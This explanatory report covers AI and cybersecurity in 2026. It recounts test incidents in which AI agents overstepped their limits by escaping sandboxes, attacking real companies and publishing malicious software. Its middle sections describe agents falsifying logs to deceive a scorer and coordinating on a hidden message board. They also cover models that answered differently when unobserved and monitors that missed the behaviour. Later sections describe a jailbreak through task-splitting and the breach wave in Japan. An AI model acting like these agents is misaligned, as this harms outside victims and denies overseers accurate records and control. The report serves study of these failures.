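Between the ministers' May declaration and their October meeting, four American developers acknowledged that models under test had broken into the computer systems of real organizations. In the largest case, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on another company, and OpenAI did not find out for more than a week. These cases are good evidence of unintended behaviour but weaker evidence of loss of control. The link between these cases and the October statement is an inference.

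The tests at OpenAI and Anthropic measured how well a model can attack computers, which helps a developer decide what safeguards the model needs. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret text, the "flag". Testers switch off many of the usual safeguards to see everything the model can do. The testers had told these models to break into something, but not into the organizations that the models attacked.

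### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running a set of 898 such exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some of those were impossible.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), stuck agents began leaving each other messages in a shared service meant for installing software. They also exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and over the following days they took passwords and a limited amount of private data.

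OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

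Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, which the company announced on 16 July. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected it to the intrusion on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part the next day, ten days after the break-in.

In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant. Their staff blocked one route and rebuilt the service, which wiped the board. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild, agents set up a new board.

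### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic started on 23 July, found three incidents the next day and reported them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, which it disclosed in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. By then it had searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

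Anthropic had told all four models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises. The instructions did not name any system as off limits.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one it was looking for, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5, the model that the US government had withdrawn from foreign users in June, published malicious software in a public library that programmers use worldwide. Fifteen outside systems installed the software before the library removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new software for threats. One of the firms leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's database.

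The third, an internal research model, broke into an unrelated company after it failed to reach its fictional target. The fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, broke into outside systems in January after it tried to abandon its task and found no way to do so.

Anthropic noticed all four incidents itself, long after they happened. It disclosed the earliest of the first three, which dated from April, at least three months later, and the January incident more than seven months later. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. A government that learned of AI incidents only from victims would probably have missed these, which is a practical reason to want reports from developers too.

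### The cases at the UK institute, Meta and Google

On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and the Indian Express reported the Google case in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). These cases matter here mostly because they show that the problem extended beyond one or two developers. The argument over what the incidents mean relies on the much fuller accounts from OpenAI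 and Anthropic.

### A faulty test or faulty reasoning?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software around a model, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour fits what people want from it.) On this reading, somebody mistakenly left access open, and the models, believing their instructions, took everything they could reach to be part of the exercise. A human given false information might have made the same mistake. McKerchar took a similar view in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos. McKerchar had described the OpenAI case as mainly about containment, and saw the same lessons in Anthropic's.

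In September, Anthropic largely withdrew this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. After further experiments, it described two faults in the models: *biased reasoning*, which meant reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

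The best evidence concerns Mythos 5, which wrote early in the run that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay" and then concluded that the internet it saw was simulated. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps.

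Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger hints that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. It reliably gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

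This is hard to explain as an honest mistake, because a model acting only on a false belief should have stopped more often once it wrote that the target was probably real. However, another model partly makes up the replies in a replay, so Anthropic is less certain about such results than about the original records.

The models did not all respond to the evidence in the same way:

| Model | Written reasoning about the target | What followed |
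|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, but part of the exercise | It continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of an elaborate simulation | It continued until the session timed out |
| Anthropic's research model | At first a copy of the internet, later a real system | It stopped |
| OpenAI's agents | Often outside the assigned task | About 700 joined the attack, and some others refused |

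In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it had examined by then, stopped the attack without prompting. But when researchers replayed the run, the model continued the attack in most versions, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, and the faults in its reasoning explain much of what it did there. Both had to be present, and a developer can fix a misconfiguration much faster than faulty reasoning. OpenAI's agents instead escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Poor testing still contributed, because OpenAI had not switched on the monitors it uses elsewhere. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

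Newer models do better, though far from perfectly. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before acting, both later models wrote each time that the environment was simulated. They happened to be right, so it is difficult to say what they would do on the real internet.

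### Concealment, and how far to trust the findings

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence of its actions, no coordination between agents, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. However, when researchers asked Mythos 5 whether it might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic considers the effect small, but it suggests that what the model writes depends partly on who will read it.

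METR found that agents at OpenAI had researched at length how to edit or delete the logs of their own work, and that about 7% of the logs it evaluated contained some falsified entries. All the falsification that METR saw was small in scale and apparently meant to fool the scorer, which the agents expected to read the logs. An agent that can deceive a scorer this way might also deceive a human investigator, whatever its purpose.

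Both inquiries have limits. Anthropic was investigating itself, and it relied heavily on AI models to classify the records. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR. METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but was aware while drafting the report that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

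Anthropic concedes that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that nobody yet knows how to build tests that reliably predict a model's behaviour in use. It also notes that models do not always write down all their reasoning, so people who read what is written can miss something. The finding that Claude concealed nothing therefore depends on how reliable the methods used to reach it are.

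A test of Anthropic's monitors showed that the ones looking for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they judged from that reasoning that the model's actions had no real consequences. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

### Were these cases loss of control?

OpenAI and Anthropic could both stop their tests once they knew what was happening, so in this sense neither company had lost control. OpenAI began shutting down runs on 19 July, and its account describes no agent that resisted. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records.

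But OpenAI did not know about the attack until it was over, so being able to stop it was of little use. Its early July correction had also failed within days. The agents also took direction from each other. In one exchange, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued.

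Anthropic's replays show a milder version of the problem. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 just before its next step to stay within the exercise, it stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. The model could still follow the instruction, but its recent activity weakened the reminder's effect.

OpenAI's case comes closest to loss of control, though I would call it a serious failure of oversight.

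The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and some had already worked on falsifying their own records. A system with both abilities could make itself much harder to find and switch off. The published accounts do not show any agent using them for that purpose. OpenAI described the danger as mostly a future one, calling the incident a "warning shot" and writing of the "possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

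The cases are also weak evidence about ordinary use, because the testers had asked for attacks and removed safeguards. OpenAI found that the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. But developers run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them, and safeguards on finished products do not help then.

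The first step towards better evidence would be to examine the days after 13 July, when the agents moved into OpenAI's own systems. METR's inquiry stopped at that date, so outsiders have not independently examined the part of the incident most relevant to loss of control. Researchers could also test whether a model obeys an order to stop when stopping means failing its task and it has the access to keep itself running. Studying incidents from everyday use, with safeguards switched on, would show whether the problem extends beyond hacking exercises.

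### Did the incidents shape the October statement?

春夏冬's point-by-point account of the chair's statement mentions none of these incidents, and neither do the remarks it reports from Japan's minister, so any link between the incidents and the meeting is an inference.

The disclosures more plausibly explain why the subject reached the ministers' agenda in 2026 than where the chair's wording came from. The timing supports a connection, since the disclosures began in July and the chair's new points in October, on unintended behaviour, incidents and measures before deployment, all fit what had happened in the tests. But safety researchers had worried about loss of control for years, and officials could have taken the wording from them without any new incident.

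## How much does advanced AI help people who attack computer systems?

Advanced AI helps attackers work faster and lets a few people attack many targets at once, mostly with existing methods. Government tests show that models are quickly getting better at hacking, and AI developers have documented break-ins in which AI did most of the technical work. The evidence on how much extra damage this causes is much weaker.

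### The Five Eyes warning of 22 June

Five days after the Evian summit ended, the heads of six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes issued a joint warning about frontier AI. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the first three of which belong to the G7. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published, the agency heads predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

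The agencies did not say exactly what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took them to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available to the public. That prediction is narrower and easier to check than a prediction that AI would transform attack and defence. Models with such abilities already existed in June, but their developers restricted who could use them.

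The agencies asked organizations to do five things:

1. Disconnect systems that do not need to be online, and limit access to the rest.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
4. Check who can reach critical systems, and require strong logins.
5. Rehearse the response to a break-in before one happens.

The agencies also told boards to treat cybersecurity as their own responsibility and to use AI in defence. None of the five steps requires knowledge of AI. The six-person travel agency could start by unplugging an old booking server and turning on two-step login. The agencies conceded that the steps were "not new" but called them urgent.

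The Five Eyes agencies gave no data, cases or sources for the prediction. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the three-page text "light on details". The agencies may have had secret evidence, but outsiders cannot check it. Some of the public support came from companies that sell security products. Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, quoted two of them, Check Point and Absolute Security. Both endorsed the warning, and Absolute Security said Britain needed "AI-powered cyber resilience strategies". The case for the warning therefore depends on other evidence.

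### What the British tests measured

Some of the best public evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 and sells neither AI nor security products. In one of its methods, AISI gives a model self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, which the model must complete alone. It rates each exercise by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the exercises and relied on estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

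In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends. The trend lines are rough because only six exercises take an expert eight hours or more. The two newest models solved nearly all of those, so the exercises could no longer show how good the models were.

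AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack from a first foothold.

| Range | What the model faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps and about 20 machines, weakly defended; about 20 hours' work for an expert | Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A second range that no model had solved before | Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
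| Zero Energy | Stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

AISI published the last result on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. This result weakens the objection that the models in the earlier results had only followed a path the designers had planned. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

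AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would probably get less help from them. Real networks can also be harder to attack than AISI's test ranges, which as of July had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

Users can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public, so safeguards matter less for these models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the best downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. This supports the Five Eyes' "months" better than anything in their own text. If the gap stays the same, the abilities AISI saw in the Zero Energy test could reach downloadable models by about the middle of 2027. But AISI cautions that its July result does not show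 whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

Downloadable models are also cheap to run. According to AISI, one long attempt at a cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the downloadable model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also downloadable but did not get as far.

### What attackers have done with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

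The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They then split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and prepare to use it, and a person reviewed the result in two to ten minutes.

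Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. The percentage is the company's own estimate of how the group divided the work, and does not measure how much less the group would have achieved without AI. Anthropic published no evidence for blaming China and no technical traces that other security teams could look for on their own networks.

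Most attackers used AI less ambitiously, mainly to speed up their preparation, at least until early 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In 69% of them, people used Claude to develop attack tools, mainly malicious software. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines in a network they had already entered.

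The share of accounts that the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They concede that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose accounts with enough detail to study, so the percentages do not describe attackers in general.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes several groups that had gone further. A Russian-linked espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Whenever a security product detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote the software until the product no longer detected it. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another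 case, an intruder went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. In the cyber cases, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. A G7 arrangement that covered only the newest models could therefore miss much of the misuse already happening.

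Together, the reports suggest that AI saves attackers the most time when they research targets, write and disguise tools, search for weaknesses and sort stolen data. People still decide whom to attack and what to do with the proceeds.

Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret its evidence. In its report on the espionage campaign, it also argued that Claude's abilities were crucial for defence and urged security teams to try AI. But a company gains little from admitting that its product helped spies and made up results. AISI's tests show the same general trend as Anthropic's reports, so that trend is more trustworthy than any of the company's percentages.

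### Old weaknesses, found faster

By late September, months after the Five Eyes warning, software makers were issuing security updates at record rates, but no comparable rise in cyberattacks had appeared, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Organizations in several sectors were reporting attacks with software that lets an AI model operate hacking tools and was designed for authorized security tests. One such program was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The timing fits the June warning fairly well, but Martin's report gives no number for the rise, and an agency will also find more AI-assisted attacks once it starts looking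 for them.

The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. This is a strong argument against treating AI as an entirely new kind of threat. The attacks were also easy to detect because they were noisy, though the agency warned that later tools might be quieter.

But AI also makes old weaknesses more dangerous. Suppose the travel agency once left a password in a file that anyone on the internet could open. For years nobody noticed, because a firm with six employees was not worth an afternoon of a skilled hacker's time. If an AI agent can do the search for a dollar or two, even a small firm is worth searching. The NCSC similarly says that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

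### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, said the developers of Linux, an operating system that many servers run on, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real problems.

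Some developers try to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme offer AI systems to organizations that protect networks, CyberScoop reported. The gap AISI measured between closed and downloadable models suggests this head start may last only a few months.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. There are good reasons to believe this. An attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence, but a defender's agent that wrongly blocks the payment system can close a business for the day. After a flaw is found, the software maker also has to write a fix and every customer has to install it, and attackers can still exploit the flaw against any customer who has not.

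Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders will probably depend on the organization. A large software company can have AI check its code before release and send repairs to customers automatically. A hospital may have no repairs to install for equipment that the maker no longer supports, however many flaws AI finds. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology on a large scale. AI could therefore make new software safer while existing systems become riskier.

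### Chemical, biological and radiological misuse

The October chair's statement also listed the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, for which there is less public evidence than for cyberattacks. The best official assessment is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests in areas that include chemistry and biology. AISI concluded that models were improving rapidly in every area it tested and quickly overtaking human experts' scores. The report is a year old, so it probably understates what current models can do. However, even with good answers from a model, anyone who wants to build a weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. There are also signs of attempted misuse, as Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and had tightened its safeguards,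 according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. The UK government (2025) does not list radiological weapons among the main areas of AISI's report. The main obstacle to building them, as with nuclear weapons, is probably obtaining the material. Of the three, biology currently gives the most reason for concern.

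## How sharply did unauthorized access rise in Japan, and was AI the cause?

In early October 2026, Japanese companies reported unauthorized access about 15 times as often as in the previous fiscal year. The number of separate attacks probably grew much less, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead hundreds of companies to file reports. AI very probably helped the attackers, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

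### A slow rise, then a jump

The Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's data protection regulator, counted 2,094 reports of unauthorized access between 1 April and 16 October in its table *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). It had received 1,256 in all of fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026, according to Kyodo News figures in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

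| Period | Reports | Reports per day | Over 1 million people affected | Size unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | 1,256 | 3.4 | – | – |
| April 2026 | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

From April to September, companies filed about 7 reports a day, twice the rate of fiscal 2025, and the number rose every month after May. In October it jumped to 52 a day, five times the September rate. Steadily improving AI models might explain the slow rise, but they would not necessarily explain the jump.

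The comparison with fiscal 2025 is approximate. The Commission's 2026 figures are preliminary, and Xinhua does not say whether the older total leaves out the same industries.

The Commission put the number of people affected since April at about 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population. That figure counts a person once for each leak, and companies must also report leaks that they only suspect. Most of the reports, 1,681 of them, concerned 100,000 people or fewer. Another 62 concerned up to a million people, 35 up to ten million, and six more than ten million. In 310 cases the company did not yet know how many people were affected. The 41 reports of more than a million people make up 2% of the total but account for at least 95 million of the 260 million people, and more than half of those reports arrived in October.

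Press accounts of these sizes differ in the categories and periods they cover. For October, Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) listed 588 reports affecting fewer than 100,000 people, 18 affecting between one and ten million, and four affecting more. These add up to 610, not 830, because the article left out 23 leaks affecting between 100,000 and one million people and 197 of unknown size. Xinhua's figure of six leaks above ten million is also correct because it counts from April.

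### One break-in, many reports

The Commission counts reports by companies, not attacks. Suppose the six-person travel agency sends its newsletter through an e-mail service that 300 other small firms also use. If a thief breaks into the service and copies every customer list, that one attack could produce 302 reports, because each of the 301 firms may have to report a leak, and so may the service. The Commission warns in a footnote to its table that a contractor and its client may both have reported the same event.

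This happened on a large scale during the wave. On 7 October, IDC Frontier, a cloud subsidiary of SoftBank, reported a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand money. The outage hit 495 companies and local governments, according to *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is unclear how many of them filed a report. Even if all 495 did, 335 reports would remain for the first 16 days of October, or about 21 a day, still twice the September rate. The attack on IDC Frontier therefore cannot explain the whole jump, though other suppliers may also have been attacked.

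Until the summer, providers of cloud services for businesses, such as e-mail distribution and customer analysis, suffered fewer than ten breaches a month, according to a private survey by MM Research Institute. The number began to surge in October and reached 52 in November, about a fifth of the 237 breaches the institute counted that month (Jiji Press, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan*, 2026). On 13 November, an attack on KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company reports its breach, this attack alone will produce more reports than the Commission received from April to mid-October.

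The Commission's count also leaves out breaches at government bodies and at companies that report through another ministry, including those in finance and telecommunications. The true number of victims could therefore be higher than the count, although the number of attacks is lower.

Attacks did increase, but probably by much less than 15-fold. Counts of public announcements give a better idea of the size of the rise. Trend Micro's *2025年の国内セキュリティインシデントを振り返る* (2025) found 559 announced incidents in Japan in 2025, or 1.5 a day. By 9 October 2026, the security company Macnica had counted 25 leaks caused by cyberattacks that month, nearly three a day, and MM Research Institute's November figure works out at about eight a day. The three organizations count differently, so these figures support only a rough estimate that announced breaches rose to between two and five times their 2025 rate. ScanNetSecurity's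 *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026) reported that Tokyo Shoko Research, which tracks listed companies and their subsidiaries, also found a record number of leaks and losses of personal data for January to October.

### The companies, and what the attackers did

Attackers hit companies in many industries. The car-sharing service Times Car lost data from about 6.6 million member accounts in September, including images of driving licences. The railway company JR East lost the e-mail addresses of 1.67 million customers. Burger King Japan lost the details of about 11.18 million app members, and the convenience-store chain Lawson lost at least 2.15 million customer accounts, according to Li's *日本個資外洩危機* (2026), which compiles other outlets' reports. In the last days of October, Sony Life Insurance, the discount retailer Don Quijote, the games publisher Bandai Namco, All Nippon Airways and the operator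 of the Muji shops announced possible leaks.

The harm to victims varied greatly. An e-mail address alone is of limited use to a thief, but a driving licence can help someone take out a loan in another person's name. After the Times Car leak, Japan's Financial Services Agency told banks to accept only identity documents with a chip. Some attacks also stopped physical work. The outage at IDC Frontier halted a logistics company's system at 17 sites and took Ibaraki Prefecture's websites offline.

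The National Cybersecurity Office, which coordinates cyber defence from within the Cabinet Secretariat, described the usual method on 26 October. According to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026), the attackers work in four steps:

1. They survey websites and apps in Japan that are open to the internet, checking each one exhaustively.
2. When they find a way in, they enter the web server.
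3. From there they look for databases, especially ones with personal information.
4. They copy the data within a fairly short time.

The office added that such cases had surged in October and spread beyond online shops, the traditional target. It thought the attackers were very likely using AI to study targets and break in. In a further warning on 5 November, it said they might be combining weaknesses that each looked minor, as 日本時事新聞's *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い 政府が事業者に注意喚起、低リスクの弱点も組み合わせ侵入か* (2026) reported.

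Attackers could plausibly use AI to combine minor weaknesses. A company with a hundred known flaws usually repairs the serious ones first and may leave the rest for months. The travel agency might have a forgotten test account on its website and a booking page with more access to the customer database than it needs. Neither looks urgent, but together they may let a stranger obtain the customer list. An AI agent can try many such combinations with little effort.

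Researchers have traced a few campaigns in more detail. Paganini (2026), in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, concluded that AI helped the attackers work on a larger scale, but that they still succeeded mainly because of old systems and weak security. Gooding (2026), in *Cyberattacks Are Skyrocketing in Japan as Researchers Trace AI-Assisted Intrusions*, also described AI-assisted break-ins and the growing pressure on companies to install security fixes. The article appeared on the blog of Socket, which sells software security products. These cases are good evidence that some attackers used AI, but three campaigns are far too few to show what share of the breaches involved it.

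It is also unclear who was behind most of the attacks. Tom Kellermann of TrendAI, a unit of Trend Micro, attributed many of them to Russian-speaking criminal groups such as LockBit and Qilin, in some cases with suspected help from North Korean hackers (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026, *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses*).

### Five explanations

Officials, researchers and journalists have mostly tried to explain why attacks increased. But shared suppliers and more diligent reporting could also have raised the number of reports without a matching rise in attacks.

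| Explanation | Evidence | The slow rise, April to September | The jump in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI removed the language barrier | Weak | Possibly a little | Hardly |
| AI finds flaws faster | Moderate | Probably | Possibly much of it |
| Old systems and slow patching | Strong that they matter | Not alone | Not alone |
| Shared suppliers | Strong | Very little | Probably a large part |
| More diligent reporting | Moderate | A little | Some |

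For years, the language barrier made it hard for foreign criminals to negotiate a ransom with a Japanese company or write an e-mail that a Japanese employee would trust. AI now does both well. A researcher at a British defence and security institute argued that this has made Japan a more attractive target, according to News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*.

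This explanation fits ransomware and fraud better than the October thefts, because someone who copies a database through a website flaw does not have to write to anyone in Japanese. Qilin had also attacked the brewer Asahi in September 2025, a year before the jump, so the language barrier was already low enough for at least one foreign group.

Language may matter more after data is stolen, when criminals use it to deceive people. In September, criminals sent fraudulent e-mails to people with hotel reservations, quoting their actual booking details and asking for their credit card numbers. If AI makes it easier to write such messages and to match records from several leaks, stolen Japanese data becomes more valuable, and criminals have more reason to steal it. I have seen no figures on prices or profits that could be used to test this.

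*Finding flaws faster.* The National Cybersecurity Office's judgement is the most authoritative evidence for this explanation, because the office receives information from across the government. In News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise*, Yutaka Sejiyama of Macnica went further, saying there was "no doubt" that attackers were using AI extensively. Sejiyama thinks they probably use downloadable models.

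But Sejiyama was "judging from the circumstances", and the office's published reasoning also seems circumstantial. Criminals have long used ordinary programs to scan thousands of websites for known flaws, so exhaustive searching and quick theft do not prove that AI was involved. Better evidence would be attackers' own records, or traces of AI tools on victims' servers, from a large sample of the breaches. Several news reports nevertheless describe the whole wave as "AI-powered".

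The timing gives this explanation some support. Britain's NCSC also noticed more AI-assisted attacks from September, which suggests the cause is not specific to Japan. The models that criminals can download had been improving for months, which fits the slow rise. The jump is harder to explain this way, unless a new tool or method spread among criminals around the end of September. That may have happened, but nobody has identified one.

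*Old systems and slow patching.* There is plenty of evidence that weak security let attackers in. MLex's *Japan sees rise in data-breach notifications in April-June, PPC says* (2026) reports that the Commission gave guidance or advice in 141 cases between April and June, some of them involving poor safeguards that left systems open to attack through flaws in VPNs (the software staff use to connect from outside). In September, the government's Digital Agency disclosed that attackers had used a flaw in a VPN device to take data on about 246,000 government personnel.

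But Japan's systems were also old in 2025, so their age alone doesn't explain a fivefold jump in October. It is better understood as a condition that made the wave possible. A newly discovered flaw can turn such a weakness into a sudden crisis, and in the second half of October companies rushed to protect themselves against flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. That rush came after the Commission's count had ended, however, so the flaws probably explain little of the jump.

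The criminal group Qilin has described Japan's computer security as among the weakest in the world, but it has an obvious reason to say so because it wants its next victim to pay.

Breaches at shared suppliers may explain the jump. The timing fits unusually well, since MM Research Institute's figures show that breaches at cloud providers stayed low until the summer and then surged in October. Suppliers also attract attackers because one break-in yields many companies' data. AI may have contributed too, if attackers used it to find flaws at the suppliers and reports from the suppliers' customers then multiplied the total.

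The Commission could settle much of the question by grouping reports that stem from the same attack and publishing the number of attacks alongside the number of reports. If the October reports came from 200 separate attacks, for example, the increase would be much closer to the one in public announcements.

More diligent reporting may explain part of the rise. The minister for digital transformation, Toshiharu Furukawa, warned the public about the leaks on 6 October, and the Commission warned businesses the next day in its notice *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表* (2026). Some companies probably checked their logs as a result and found break-ins they would otherwise have missed or discovered later. Reports of leaks of unknown size support this explanation, as they rose from 6% of all reports in April to August to 19% in September and 24% in early October. This suggests that more companies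 were reporting before they knew what they had lost, but the share would also have risen if more clients were waiting for a supplier to tell them what had leaked.

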